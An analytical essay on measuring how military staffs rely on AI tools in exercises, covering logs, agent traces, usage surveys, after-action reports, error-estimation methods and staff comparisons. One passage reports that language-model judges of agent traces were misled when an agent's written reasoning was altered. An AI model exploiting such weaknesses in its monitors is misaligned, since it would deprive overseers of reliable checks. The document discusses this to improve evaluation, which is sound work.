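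Analysts can search the finished order for runs of words that match the AI's output. This works fairly well for whole sentences, but it misses a grid reference that someone retyped or read aloud. It also finds false matches, because orders contain many standard phrases that any trained officer would use. Running the same search on orders written before the staff had the tool would show how many matches arise by chance.

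When an officer uses a second tool, the log of the first can suggest the opposite of what happened. An officer might draft a paragraph with one of the models on the Pentagon's portal, ask another to look for errors, and then paste the text into the order unchanged. In the drafting tool's log, the officer would appear to have accepted the output without checking it. The other log would show a question about text of unknown origin. An analyst would need both logs to see that the officer had checked the draft, although one language model may well miss another's errors. An officer who abandons a correct draft because a different tool answered sooner will look, in the log of the abandoned tool, like someone who distrusts AI.

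To join such logs, analysts need each one to use the same user identifier and the same clock. They also need to know which tools the staff used, including any on personal phones, and they will probably have to ask the staff.

### Agents that act through many steps

An AI agent pursues a goal through a series of steps, which may include choosing databases to query, operating other software, storing notes and handing parts of the job to other agents. Unlike a chatbot's prompt and answer, this work doesn't fit on one line of a log. Richard and colleagues argue for examining the agent's whole path, which they call a trajectory, because an acceptable final answer can hide a wrong choice of tool or an unsafe step.

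In one scenario described by Richard and colleagues, a planning agent assigns supply, strikes and intelligence collection to three subagents and combines their results into a course of action. Each subagent's plan may be sound by itself, but the plans may assume different timetables or positions for the same forces. If the log keeps only the finished course of action and the commander's approval, nobody can trace the conflict to its origin. Richard and colleagues add that staff officers used to do this coordination themselves, and that their conversations included checks that disappear when an agent takes over. For example, a sergeant who knows that the fuel point has moved can't correct the mistake if no one nearby is discussing fuel.

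In another scenario, an agent's memory causes trouble at shift change. The agent maintains a picture of the ships in an area from one watch to the next, and it passes on sensor observations and its own earlier inferences without marking which is which. The officer who takes over may therefore rely on an inference the software made eight hours earlier, during someone else's watch. To show which items are inferences, the software has to label each one with its origin when it creates it. Richard and colleagues report that systems rarely do so in practice.

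A trace lists each step of an agent's work with its time, including when the system created, changed or shut down an agent. A replay system also saves every model response, tool result and retrieved document, so that testers can run the episode again in isolation. A trace shows which items the agent used but not which of them caused its decision. Replay reproduces only the interactions that the recorder captured, which may not include everything that mattered in the live system.

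To find a cause, testers can change one stored item and hold the rest constant. For the fuel paragraph, they would run the task many times with the old estimate and many times with the new one, because the same agent can take different paths from identical inputs. For the same reason, two headquarters using the same agent on the same problem may receive different options, so an analyst has to judge each staff on the options it saw.

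When traces are too long for people to read in full, a language model can act as a judge and apply a written rubric to each one. But Richard and colleagues cite an experiment in which changing an agent's written reasoning, but not its actions, raised such a judge's false-positive rate by up to 90%. They consider these judges better suited to exploring and sorting traces than to certifying a system. People should at least code a sample of the same traces, so that analysts can measure agreement between the model and the human coders as they would between two observers.

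To help assess how much officers rely on the AI, the log should also record how many items were waiting when someone approved one, because an approval given with forty more in the queue is different evidence of reliance from one given with none. An agent that reallocates units continuously sets the pace of the work, and the officer has the least time for each recommendation when the fighting is fastest.

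Richard and colleagues inferred most of these problems from published methods and did not test an agent in a headquarters. They excluded the question of whether operators can supervise agents effectively because it requires studies with people. Their work is a good guide to what a log should contain, but it provides no evidence of how staffs behave.

### Usage data at a staff college

The Marine Corps Command and Staff College has published some evidence of that kind. It held five planning exercises in the 2024–2025 academic year and gave a small number of students a language-model tool in four of them. *Human-Machine Planning* (Chapa and Cantu, 2025) draws on the vendor's data on how often students used the tool and on surveys of the students. One author taught at the college and the other had graduated from it. They describe the tool as model-agnostic, meaning that it doesn't depend on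 a particular language model, and don't name any model. Whatever models the students used were well behind those of December 2026.

Students were far more likely to use the tool early in planning, especially during mission analysis, when a staff works out what its orders require. Those who kept using it in the later steps rated its answers more highly.

Students were also more eager to use the tool outside their own specialities. An Army artillery officer told the researchers that he was much more eager to use it when the exercise made him a supply or information planner. He expected it to be better on the basics of an unfamiliar field than on the finer points of his own. In the last and largest exercise, many students worked within their specialities and felt little need to use it. Those who did often found that the answers repeated what they already knew.

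Group work had a similar effect. Students often turned to one another instead of the tool to settle questions and improve their products. Many had also started out enthusiastic but, with little experience of language models, struggled to get useful results and became frustrated.

The usage data alone could support only the claim that AI use declined from early to late steps. Chapa and Cantu publish no usage figures, so readers can't judge how strong even that evidence is. A count of prompts would favour mission analysis if that step lasted longer, so prompts per hour would be a fairer measure.

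The data don't explain the decline. Chapa and Cantu associate mission analysis with divergent thinking, in which planners generate many ideas before narrowing them down, and they think language models are most obviously valuable for that. Their interpretation is reasonable, but mission analysis also involves a lot of reading, and students may have wanted summaries. Or they may have tried the tool at the start of each exercise, been disappointed and stopped, which would fit the frustration the authors report.

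The finding on expertise relies on what students told the researchers. Usage data could test it if the log recorded each user's role and analysts had a list of everyone's speciality. They could then compare each officer's use inside and outside their own field. Comparing the final exercise with earlier ones is a much weaker test. More students were working within their specialities in the final exercise, but the staffs were also larger, so there were more colleagues to ask, and the novelty may have worn off by the end of the year. Any of these could have reduced use, and the log would not show which one did.

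Group work is even harder to find in a log, because a conversation across a table creates no entry. An analyst who saw an hour with no entries could not tell whether the students were discussing the plan or taking a break. The surveys and the authors' presence were essential to this finding.

The higher ratings from students who persisted may not mean that anyone's answers improved, because, as Chapa and Cantu acknowledge, these students may be a self-selected group. Suppose five students rate the tool 4 out of 5 and another five rate it 2, for an average of 3. If those who gave it 2 stop using it, the average among users rises to 4 although nobody has changed their mind. A log that linked each rating to a user would let analysts follow the same people over time.

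An expert who ignores an output because she already knew the answer also complicates measurement. The log shows that the output went unused, which looks like under-reliance even though the plan lost nothing. The menu of reasons for not using an output should therefore include "already had this".

Chapa and Cantu recommend that planning teams consult AI at set checkpoints, such as when they compare courses of action. That would make the logs easier to analyse, since every team would face the same choice at the same stage. But usage would no longer show how useful people found the tool, because they would have to open it.

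### Two staffs with the same acceptance rate

Better usage data would still not show whether students were right to accept the AI outputs they did. In an invented example, two staffs each receive 200 AI outputs, 160 right and 40 wrong, and accept or reject each one.

| | Staff A | Staff B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right outputs kept, of 160 | 150 | 130 |
| Wrong outputs kept, of 40 | 12 | 32 |
| All outputs kept, of 200 | 162 (81%) | 162 (81%) |
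| Over-reliance (wrong outputs kept) | 30% | 80% |
| Under-reliance (right outputs rejected) | about 6% | about 19% |

A log of acceptances would show that both staffs accept 81% of outputs, but Staff A catches most of the errors. Staff B accepts 81% of the correct outputs and 80% of the wrong ones, so its decisions have almost nothing to do with whether the output is correct.

The reason is that the acceptance rate mixes two quantities. If *p* is the share of outputs that are right, *u* is the rate of under-reliance and *o* is the rate of over-reliance, then:

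acceptance rate = *p*(1 − *u*) + (1 − *p*)*o*

For Staff A this is 0.75 + 0.06, and for Staff B it is 0.65 + 0.16, but many other pairs also add up to 0.81. A staff that kept 162 of these 200 outputs could have kept anywhere from 2 to all 40 of the wrong ones, so its over-reliance could be between 5% and 100%. In practice, an analyst with only the log wouldn't know *p* either.

The analyst needs to know which outputs were wrong, and more log entries of the same kind won't show that. But the analyst may not have to check all 200 outputs. A random sample of 40 would contain about eight wrong ones. If it contained exactly eight, Staff A would have kept two or three of them on average and Staff B six or seven. An analyst who called a staff over-reliant for keeping five or more of the eight would misjudge each of these staffs about 4% of the time. Distinguishing between staffs that differed less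 would require a larger sample.

The sample has to include rejected outputs. If reviewers checked only what went into the orders, they would find errors in about 7% of Staff A's material and 20% of Staff B's, but they would not learn that Staff B had thrown away 30 correct outputs. The software therefore has to save unused drafts as well as finished documents.

AI outputs often mix right and wrong statements, so reviewers should score each factual statement separately. They can't check a judgement such as "the enemy will probably attack in the north" against the simulation, so they would need experts to assess it, and the experts may disagree.

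### The plan that the Pentagon's test office refused

In 2022 the Army wanted to assess a new version of its intelligence system, the Distributed Common Ground System – Army. Palantir had the contract to supply software that would combine data from hundreds of sources and let analysts search it. The Pentagon's independent test office, the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), declined to approve the assessment plan because of the need for ground truth.

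According to DOT&E's *Distributed Common Ground System*, the Army planned to collect test officers' observations, surveys, interviews and screenshots from users' computers. DOT&E concluded that these data were "not adequate to determine the accuracy or completeness" of the system's picture of the battlefield. A screenshot records what an analyst saw at one moment, and an interview can establish whether the analyst believed it, but neither shows whether an enemy unit was there or whether the system had left one out.

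The Army's "Test Harness" combined simulation with tools for collecting and processing data, but it didn't work as designed, so testers used manual and partly automated methods instead. The Army had also planned a field test for June 2021 as its source of quantitative performance data, but reduced it to a laboratory test with a small data sample.

The assessment went ahead anyway, from 29 September to 13 October 2022. It gave the Army useful information for improving the system, but DOT&E reported that it could not determine whether users had received accurate and complete intelligence products.

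Part of the difficulty was probably that the assessment used real intelligence feeds. These made it realistic, but testers had no authoritative record of the true situation to check the software against. In a command-post exercise, the simulation records where enemy units are. Testers could compare that record with the software's picture, and then with what the staff did in response.

The test office was evaluating the software rather than its users, but its objection also applies to studies of reliance. A complete log of clicks and prompts would not have fixed the plan, because it too would have shown only what the system displayed and what users did.

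### A prototype without a record of its users

Sometimes there is no log. Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) is the Army's new system for connecting soldiers, sensors, vehicles and commanders. In 2025 Anduril won a $100 million contract to build a prototype with Palantir, Microsoft and several smaller companies. On 5 September 2025 Gabriele Chiulli, chief technology officer in the office of the Army's chief information officer, signed a highly critical memo on NGC2's security.

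Breaking Defense obtained the memo and published its story, *Army says it’s mitigated ‘critical’ cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype* (Pomerleau), on 1 October. The story quoted Chiulli's complaint of a "rush to get capabilities into the system without actual oversight". Reuters also saw the memo, and *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system 'very high risk,' US Army memo* (Stone, 2025) reported that any authorised user could open every application and all data, whatever their clearance or need, and that the system did not log what users did. "We cannot see what users are doing," Chiulli wrote. According to the memo, the platform also hosted outside applications that the Army had not assessed for security, one of which had 25 serious flaws in its code.

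The Army's chief information officer, Leonel Garciga, replied that the review had helped the programme office and the vendor sort through the vulnerabilities and "put mitigations in place" (Collins, 2025, *Army Discovers, Immediately Resolves NGC2 Cybersecurity Risks*). Garciga told Stone that many problems had taken only days or weeks to fix and that he thought one application still had some vulnerabilities. Anduril said the memo was "an outdated snapshot" and normal development had already dealt with the concerns. Palantir said no one had found vulnerabilities in its own platform.

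These replies are plausible for an early prototype, and security reviews are meant to find such faults. But none of the replies specified what the system now logs. Any exercise on the version Chiulli reviewed would have left researchers without a record of user activity, and a later fix can't create one. Anduril could still publicise results from a live-fire exercise at Fort Carson, where soldiers fired 26 howitzer missions with its software alongside crews using the older system, because people can count and time missions without a log of user actions. Without such a log, researchers would have needed an observer to find out whether a soldier checked a target before passing it on.

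The Army has since tightened its procedures. Joe Welch, who oversees the modernisation of command and control, says in Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026) that every application goes through code scans, risk assessments and technical reviews before soldiers use it in operations. In October 2026 Anduril won a five-year contract worth up to $1.8 billion to extend the system to more units, starting with I Corps, according to *Army awards Anduril contract worth up to $1.8B over five years* (Lawrence, 2026).

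A log that satisfied Chiulli might still be of little use for studying reliance. Security staff need to know who opened which file and when, but they have much less reason to keep a rejected draft or a paragraph as it read before an officer corrected the fuel site. If researchers want those records from I Corps's exercises, they will have to ask for them while the Army and Anduril are still deciding what the software stores.

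## After-action reports and participants' own accounts

Participants can describe what they did even when nobody kept a log or sent a researcher. The staff discusses the exercise in an after-action review, someone writes a report, and occasionally an officer publishes an article or a commander talks to journalists. These accounts often explain why a staff used a tool for one planning step and not another, which a log can't do, but they leave out any errors the participants didn't notice.

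### From a review to a lesson

An after-action review is a guided discussion in which a unit goes over its plan, establishes what happened, discusses why the two differed, and agrees on what to keep doing and what to change. At the US Army's training centres, an observer coach/trainer usually leads it. The coach brings notes and often a replay of the battle, so that people can discuss causes instead of arguing about who was where.

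Suppose a language model writes the logistics officer's fuel paragraph, and the section chief approves it without asking where the refuelling site came from. The trucks drive to an empty site, and the regiment, which was due to refuel and cross the river at dawn, crosses three hours late. At the review, someone explains that the running estimate was out of date, the logistics chief agrees to update it at every shift change, and the group moves on. This is a good review, because the fix is easy and would probably have prevented the delay, but nobody needed to mention the model or the unchecked approval to arrive at it.

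The group also had no reason to discuss the other 40 paragraphs that the model drafted that week. The staff may have checked all of them or none. A review is meant to improve the unit, so tired people with two hours to talk are right to focus on a memorable failure that they can fix. But a researcher also needs the uneventful cases to calculate how often a staff checks AI output.

Participants also leave things out of their accounts because they are embarrassed. Coaches encourage junior people to speak freely, but an officer who pasted in a draft without reading it may still blame the old estimate, which is also a true explanation.

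The written report is shorter than the discussion, and its readers are mostly people preparing for the next exercise. A finding such as "fuel estimate out of date at shift change" is useful to them, but the model version and the argument over whose job it was to check the site are not. That argument may still have been the best evidence of how the section divided the work of checking.

Some observations then go to the Center for Army Lessons Learned, which looks for root causes and trends. Its central database is the Joint Lessons Learned Information System. The Quick-Fire dashboard tracks observations from exercises, experiments and operations until they become finished lessons, and shows them alongside doctrine, training tasks and readiness data. Users need a military access card to open it.

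A lesson in this system usually recommends a change that an organisation can make, for example to doctrine, training or equipment. The fuel case would fit most easily among existing complaints about running estimates, the subject of a paper the centre published in September 2024, subtitled "Crawling When We Need to Run". The lesson would then no longer mention the language model. Anyone who later searched the database for AI errors would not find this one, and might take its absence as a sign that the AI had worked well.

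The centre's public list had 17 publications dated January to June 2026, and none has AI in its title. This is weak evidence that the centre has written little about AI, because a title seldom covers everything in a document and the restricted site may hold more. The Army is building VICTOR, an AI-powered platform meant to help soldiers find and share operational knowledge, according to AFCEA's *Army Progressing on AI Systems for Modernization* (2026). Better search would make recorded lessons easier to find, but it would not recover details that nobody wrote down.

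### One brigade, two accounts

The 3rd Mobile Brigade of the 101st Airborne Division took its AI tools to the Joint Readiness Training Center at Fort Polk, Louisiana, in April 2026. Its troops fought in the field for ten days against the centre's resident opposing force, known as Geronimo, while the staff planned and wrote orders.

Three captains on that staff, Chris Lajeunesse, Joseph Palazini and James Tulskie, described the rotation in an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point. Lajeunesse was the brigade's operations planner and innovation officer. Wright (2026), in *3rd Mobile Brigade Combat Team, 101st Airborne Division Continuous Transformation*, published the transcript of a press session with the brigade's commander, Colonel Ryan Bell, on 25 June. Neither account names the models, which were much less capable than those of December 2026. Bell said that each staff section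 had "trained" its own bots on doctrine and on the brigade's formats. The sections probably loaded documents and instructions into an existing model rather than retraining it.

In the captains' best example, twelve hours into planning, the lead plans officer put on a headset, stood between a whiteboard and a map, and talked through a defensive operation for twenty minutes while the intelligence and fire support officers added detail. A transcription tool recorded what they said. Thirty minutes later, an AI tool had turned the transcript into a first draft of a brigade order in the Army's format.

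The captains consider this the most important use of AI in the rotation, because the officers supplied the plan and the software only formatted it. It also produces unusually good evidence, since anyone with the transcript and the draft can compare them line by line. If the draft includes a place or time that nobody mentioned, either it came from another document or the model fabricated it. Neither account mentions such a comparison.

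The staff also used AI to pull tasks, constraints and deadlines from the division's order, to draft the mission analysis, and to keep timelines and matrices consistent when the plan changed. The executive officer had a tool generate awkward questions about the plan and took them to a staff meeting.

| Subject | The captains' article | Colonel Bell's press session |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full orders | Three, in about 23 hours each | The order for the defence was ready 72 hours ahead |
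| Warning order | Within one hour | In under half an hour |
| Courses of action | Officers built them by hand, because this work needs human judgement and belongs with command | Officers developed them, because language models don't really understand three-dimensional space |
| Commander's intent | A machine can't take it over | "My responsibility" |
| AI errors | Four kinds, which section chiefs caught | None mentioned |
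| AI outputs checked | No figure | No figure |
| AI errors missed | No figure | No figure |

The two times for the warning order may both be right, since an order that takes 25 minutes is also out within an hour. Bell was describing what the brigade could do, perhaps at its fastest, while the captains were describing an order they had published. Each order went out in a time-stamped message, so the brigade could check the actual times in a few minutes.

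The figures for full orders are consistent. Army headquarters try to use no more than a third of the available time, leaving the rest to subordinate units. If the brigade spent 23 hours planning the defence and its battalions then had 72, it used just under a quarter of the total. Bell said that brigades at Fort Polk usually publish this order at about the time the enemy's reconnaissance arrives. His battalions had time to rehearse and to build more obstacles than they had planned, and the defence held.

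It is hard to know how much of this impressive result to credit to AI. Bell also told reporters that Geronimo never located either of his command posts, which could therefore "operate and plan continuously". The main command post, which did most of the planning, spent the first four days at an airfield before it moved into the exercise area. A staff plans faster when nobody attacks it, whether or not it uses a language model. The brigade had also trained for about a year, and neither account describes an order that the same staff wrote without AI.

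### Why the staff kept AI away from courses of action

In both accounts, people developed the courses of action, but the reasons differ. The captains argue that this work depends on imagination, a feel for terrain and the commander's sense of acceptable risk. They call this limit on AI "the correct doctrinal relationship" and say people should also decide the commander's intent, authorise fires and sign orders, all of which they see as part of command responsibility. Bell gave responsibility as his reason for writing his own intent, but he said language models are bad at developing courses of action because they handle space poorly.

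This disagreement affects what the Army should do next. If Bell is right, someone should test each new model, since a better one could change the answer. The captains' view implies that a better model would change little, because a staff that let AI draft its courses of action would have given away part of its job even if the drafts were good. Officers in the same brigade can reasonably hold either view, but a report that recorded only "AI not used for course-of-action development" would omit this disagreement.

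Bell phrased his verdict as one about language models in general, but his evidence concerns the bots his brigade had in April 2026, and he didn't say whether they had elevation data or route-planning software. The captains write that the plans officer never asked the AI for courses of action, so the rotation produced none to examine. Bell's staff may have asked for some earlier in the year, but he described no trial.

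The headline of Breaking Defense's *Army Air Assault brigade found AI tools ill-suited to tactical planning* is broader still. The brigade used AI in most stages of tactical planning, including to criticise courses of action that people had written, and was pleased with it. This seems compatible with Bell's view of the models, because an officer can dismiss a silly question about a plan in a few seconds, while a silly plan could do much more harm.

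### The errors the staff caught

The captains list four kinds of error that they saw in AI output:

- incorrect unit designations
- phase lines, which commanders use to coordinate movement across the map, in inverted order
- invented names for control measures (the lines, points and areas that an order marks on the map)
- travel times that were wrong by 30 to 60 minutes

They warn that any one of these errors could have caused troops to fire on their own side or miss a rendezvous. An innovation officer has little reason to make up embarrassing errors, so the list is credible. It is also more useful than a general warning about hallucination, because other staffs can use it to see where to look for errors.

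The captains say that the section chiefs caught these errors because they refused to treat AI output as validated, and that this "reflected training and discipline, not luck". They may well be right about the errors they list, but they could list only errors that someone caught. If one of the three orders had gone out with an invented checkpoint and a battalion had worked around it without reporting it, the captains could have written the same article.

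It may still be possible to check the brigade's three published orders. A clerk with the division's order could check most of the unit designations, phase lines and control measures, and a route planner could check the travel times. The battalions' questions about the orders would be another good source, since the battalions had to act on whatever the brigade published.

The captains' article omits the largest quantity of AI output in the rotation. Bell said that drone sensors generated more than 25,000 spot reports in ten days and that the intelligence section's bot processed all of them. At a minute each, checking them all would have taken about 42 hours of work a day, so the staff must have relied on the bot for most of them. Checking a random sample of 250 would have taken one person about four hours in total and given a rough idea of how often the bot lost or garbled a report. Neither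 account describes such a sample.

### Estimating the errors that nobody caught

A staff can estimate how many errors it missed by having two people review the same draft separately. Ecologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to count animals. For example, they catch some fish, mark them, put them back, and count how many fish in the next catch are marked.

Suppose that one reviewer finds 12 errors in a draft order and another finds 10, and that 6 of these are the same. The second reviewer found 6 of the first reviewer's 12, or half. If that reviewer also found half of all the errors in the draft, then the 10 they found are half of the total, which must be about 20:

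estimated total = (12 × 10) ÷ 6 = 20

Together the reviewers found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 different errors, so about 4 went unseen.

The estimate is rough because the numbers are so small. If the reviewers had shared five errors instead of six, the same formula would give a total of 24, with 7 unseen. A common correction for small samples gives a total of about 19, with an approximate 95% upper limit of about 25, so the draft could contain anywhere from no unseen errors to about nine. Even this rough estimate is more informative than "our section chiefs caught these errors", and pooling several orders would narrow the range.

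The calculation also depends on assumptions that a busy headquarters could easily break. Both people have to review the same version. The section chief normally corrects the draft before passing it on, so the next reader can't find the same errors, the overlap is zero and the formula fails. To avoid this, someone has to save the uncorrected draft. The reviewers must also work independently. If the second can see the first one's marks, the overlap grows and the estimate of missed errors becomes too low.

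Everything the reviewers mark also has to be a real error. A reviewer who marks clumsy phrases as mistakes will raise the estimate, because the other reviewer probably won't mark the same phrases.

The least realistic assumption is that a reviewer is equally likely to find any of the errors. A draft might contain 10 obvious errors and 20 subtle ones. If two reviewers each find 90% of the obvious errors and 10% of the subtle ones, each will find about 11 errors, and about 8 of these will be the same. The formula would then give a total of about 15 errors instead of 30. The reviewers would conclude that they had missed one error when they had missed about 16. Language models write fluently even when they are wrong, so subtle errors are a serious concern here.

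Choosing reviewers with different expertise can cause the opposite problem. An intelligence officer and a logistics officer will tend to find different errors, so their overlap will be small and the estimate too high. If neither reviewer has heard that the fuel point moved, both will fail to notice that the old site is wrong, and comparing their lists won't reveal the error. Planted errors are better for studying mistakes that both reviewers miss.

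Reviewers can estimate how many errors the software produced by reading the AI's first draft, and how many the staff let through by reading the order that the brigade published. The second count is more relevant to over-reliance, though some of those errors will be people's own. The captains believe that AI was less error-prone than people at extracting tasks from the division's order. Two reviewers could test that by applying the same method to a list of tasks that officers had compiled by hand from the same order.

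### What the Army's Key Observations say about AI

One brigade's account may be unusual. The obvious place to look for what observers saw across many staffs is the Mission Command Training Program's yearly *Key Observations* on the warfighter exercises.

The edition for fiscal year 2024 has 39 observations from four exercises, and AI appears in one observation, which is about cloud technology. In it, Blome lists Maven first among six cloud products and credits AI with providing "powerful tools for data analytics and targeting". Blome's main worry is that a headquarters may lose its internet connection in a large war, and Blome recommends that every cloud service also be available locally.

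The same observation includes a general warning about technology, that relying on tools in place of "trained and proven processes" often causes more confusion than awareness in the short term. None of the 39 observations describes a staff accepting, checking or rejecting an AI output.

The programme's observers can study that kind of behaviour, because they have already done so with other sources. Blome reports that staffs often judged the damage to enemy forces from a single image or video report, and so overestimated or underestimated the enemy's remaining strength. This is very close to a finding of over-reliance. Observers could presumably spot these errors because the simulation recorded what had really been destroyed. If software now flags the vehicles in that imagery, observers could check for the same errors and note whether a person or the software identified the vehicles.

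Checking would have been hard to assess in 2024, partly because a new intelligence system, the Army Intelligence Data Platform, arrived in the exercises so quickly that units had no standard procedures for using it. An observer who compares a staff with its own procedures can't say that the staff skipped a check if nobody had decided what the check should be.

The fiscal year 2025 edition has a chapter on experimentation, which the 2024 edition did not, but the foreword by Mower and colleagues doesn't mention AI or reliance on it. A chapter on experiments could describe new tools in detail without addressing how staffs relied on them, if it covers what the tools produced and not what staffs did next.

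These reports also take time to appear. A handbook published in February 2025 covered V Corps's exercise of March 2024. Blanco described the corps using Maven in its exercise of March 2026, which falls in fiscal year 2026. On the same schedule, the observers' findings from that exercise would come out in about February 2027.

### A regiment with a digital commander

*My Commander Is Available 24/7* (Eads, 2025) describes a command-post exercise of the 2nd Cavalry Regiment in Germany. Eads was the regiment's executive officer and had built a ChatGPT persona of its commander, Colonel Donald Neal. To build it, Eads answered ChatGPT's questions about Neal for about eight hours over several sessions and gave it Neal's written guidance to the staff, his command philosophy and a summary of his Myers-Briggs personality type. The persona, called D6.1 after Neal's callsign, dates from February 2025,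 so it began on a model almost two years older than those of December 2026.

During the exercise, D6.1 produced a problem statement, a mission statement, planning guidance and the criteria for comparing courses of action, so that the staff would not have to wait for the commander. It produced the criteria in less than 30 seconds. The captains of the 101st would probably have objected, since guidance to the staff is close to the work they wanted to reserve for a human commander.

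Eads reports that preparation for briefings fell by half and that planning cycles took little more than half as long. But the regiment changed several things at once. It stopped making PowerPoint slides and planned directly in Maven, the staff sections worked in parallel instead of in sequence, and Eads told them to accept rougher products. He credits the shorter planning cycles to parallel work. He doesn't say how long planning took before or who timed it, so we can't tell from the exercise how much D6.1 contributed.

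Telling staffs to accept rougher products makes their reliance on AI harder to judge. Eads argues that a "70%" course of action in three hours is better than a "90%" one in six to twelve, because enemy armour can travel a long way in six hours. This is a sensible trade in war, but an observer who later found an error in the plan would have difficulty knowing whether the staff had missed it or had seen it and decided it could wait. To tell the difference, the observer would need the staff to mark what it had knowingly left unfinished.

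Eads calls over-reliance a clear risk and recommends disciplined review of the persona's output, but doesn't report how often anyone reviewed it or what they found. D6.1 would have been unusually easy to test, because the real commander was available. Neal could have written his own criteria before seeing the persona's, and someone outside the staff could have compared the two. Eads writes that he used actual staff work to refine D6.1 until it mirrored Neal more closely, but he describes no blind comparison, and the article doesn't include Neal's assessment of the persona. Without that assessment, the staff might have spent the exercise following guidance that their commander would have changed.

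### Reporting AI errors as the services report mishaps

The captains and Eads could choose which errors to mention, and most staffs publish nothing. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) proposes a more regular reporting system for AI that supports military decisions. Each unit would have a Responsible AI Officer, who would document software flaws and user mistakes and report incidents to a higher authority. CSET models this system on the armed services' existing mishap reporting, which is best known for covering aircraft accidents.

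Including user mistakes is the best part of this proposal. An engineer's fault list might record that the tool failed to find the newest fuel estimate. An AI officer could add that a person supplied the old estimate and that the section chief approved the paragraph without asking for a source. The report could also give the tool's version, the stage at which someone noticed the error, and what happened as a result, all details that after-action reports tend to omit.

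Military aviation classifies events as mishaps mainly by injury or damage. That threshold would suit staff work badly, because a wrong fuel site in a simulation damages nothing, and neither does an invented control measure that a section chief deletes. A reporting scheme for staffs would have to include near misses, as NASA's confidential reporting scheme for civil aviation does. But a busy staff that had to write a page about every wrong grid reference would soon stop reporting. It would be more realistic to require one line for a caught error and a full report only for an error that reached a published order.

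People also have to feel safe reporting their own mistakes. The US services keep safety investigations separate from disciplinary ones so that pilots can speak frankly. An AI officer who belongs to the unit and is evaluated by its commander would need similar protection, particularly if the commander had just praised the tools to reporters.

Even frank reports would not produce an error rate by themselves. The services report aviation accidents per 100,000 flight hours because a squadron that flies more will normally have more accidents. An AI officer would need an equivalent, such as errors per 1,000 outputs, and only the system log can supply the number of outputs. Without that number, a unit that looks hard for errors and reports 30 will seem worse than one that never looks and reports none.

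## Comparisons run inside exercises

To learn what difference an AI tool makes, someone has to give the same problem to staffs with and without it and compare the results. Counting every AI error in a unit's orders would not show whether the unit was better off with the tool. In the fuel example, the logistics officer might have typed the wrong site by hand from the same old estimate.

Exercises suit comparisons between staffs because exercise control has already written the problem and can give it to two staffs almost as easily as to one. But staffs are expensive, and few exercises have many. Most published comparisons also score the finished plans rather than what people did with the AI's contribution, so they are better evidence of a tool's usefulness than of people's reliance on it.

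### Two teams at Fort Leavenworth

The US Army ran such a comparison more than twenty years ago. CADET, the Course of Action Development and Evaluation Tool, expanded a commander's sketch and short statement of a plan into as many as 500 scheduled tasks, with routes, supply use and expected losses. It used rules about tactics that its developers had written, not a language model, and took about 20 seconds on a laptop.

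*Decision Aids for Adversarial Planning in Military Operations* (Kott, Budd and colleagues, 2016) describes how an Army battle laboratory at Fort Leavenworth, Kansas, tried CADET as part of a larger set of planning aids. Two teams of eight majors and lieutenant colonels, with 11 to 23 years of service, took part. One planned by hand and the other used the aids. Their plans were of similar quality, but the team with the aids finished much faster.

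The experimenters mainly wanted to know whether such software would make officers plan by the book and become predictable to an enemy. They saw no sign of it. Rasch, Kott and Forbus (2002), in *AI on the Battlefield*, wrote that the experiment "dispelled concerns" about harm to the creative side of war and confirmed that the technology was suitable for deployment in the near future. That is a lot to conclude from two teams, because if the officers with the software happened to be more inventive, this could have hidden the harm the experimenters were looking for. Kott had also helped develop CADET.

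Kott and colleagues ran a separate test that was much better protected against bias. They took five brigade attacks from past exercises. For each attack, a human staff had drawn up a synchronization matrix, a table of what every part of the force does at each stage. CADET produced a matrix for the same attacks, and a retired officer edited the results. The researchers then made a disguised copy of every matrix, tidying the human ones to look machine-made and adding spelling mistakes and inconsistent terms to CADET's. Nine judges, mostly serving colonels and lieutenant colonels, each graded four matrices without knowing who or what had made them.

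CADET's average grade was 4.2 and the human staffs' was 4.4, on a scale where 5 meant typical quality. *Coalition-based Planning of Military Operations* (2016) reports that CADET won two scenarios, lost two and drew one. Kott and colleagues concluded that CADET saved time "without loss of quality". The time saving is hard to dispute, because CADET took about 0.4 person-hours per plan, against an estimated 16 for a human staff. The claim about quality is weaker because it rests on few grades. Nine judges graded four matrices each, which gives 36 grades, or about 18 per side, with a standard deviation of about 2. The true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 points in the humans' favour to 1 point in CADET's.

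The same paper includes two details about reliance on CADET, which nobody set out to measure. Users could have CADET expand a plan about ten tasks at a time and inspect each step. They typically did this a few times and then, once they trusted the software, let it produce the whole plan at once. The retired officer who edited the matrices changed no more than 2–3% of the entries. Those may have been the only entries that needed changing, but there was no record of correct entries to check the rest against.

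Users also had trouble understanding CADET's matrices, even though they knew the format. Kott and colleagues suggest that a matrix works as shorthand for its creator's reasoning but explains that reasoning poorly to anyone else. If they are right, a staff could find an AI product hard to check even when it looks just like the staff's own work.

A later design used many short battles to deal with the small number of teams. *Validation of Information Fusion* (2016) describes experiments with RAID, a program that estimated where each unit was during a simulated fight. Each experiment had 20 to 30 wargames over about two weeks, randomly divided into a test group and a control group that experts judged roughly comparable. A log stored RAID's estimated positions minute by minute, so an analyst could compare them with the simulation's own record. The wargames were less realistic, however, because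 planning lasted 15 to 30 minutes and the players usually sat in a comfortable conference room with none of the strain of a real command post.

### Three teams in Norway

Comprehensive Shield, the staff exercise at Kjevik, included a comparison of planning with and without AI in June 2025, a year before the teamwork study there. Master's students at the Norwegian Defence University College worked in a headquarters for three weeks, and three planning teams worked on the same scenario. One team used NATO's standard planning method without AI, and another used the same method with an AI decision-support system. The third also had AI but used a method that combined systems thinking with design methodology.

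Swedish Defence University's *AI tested in military operational planning exercise* reports that AI could increase creativity, improve decision support and reduce mental workload. It gives no scores and doesn't name the tool. The team that combined AI with the NATO method used it continuously and felt it gradually deepened their understanding of the problem. The design team used it less, mainly because the tool's format didn't fit their method. Someone who saw only a system log might have concluded that they distrusted the tool.

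The most informative comparison is between the first two teams, which shared a method and a scenario but had different people. If one team had an experienced planner or a better chairman, its plan might have been better for that reason, and nobody can tell. Researchers would normally look at how much teams vary when they all work the same way, but that requires more than one team on each side of the comparison.

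Suppose, for illustration, that judges score plans out of 100, and the scores of teams without AI have a standard deviation of 10 points. Two such teams, picked at random, will differ by more than 9 points about half the time. If one team with AI then beats one team without it by 10 points, that is weak evidence that AI helped, because gaps that large would be common even if it had no effect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real benefit of 10 points, researchers would need about 17 teams on each side.

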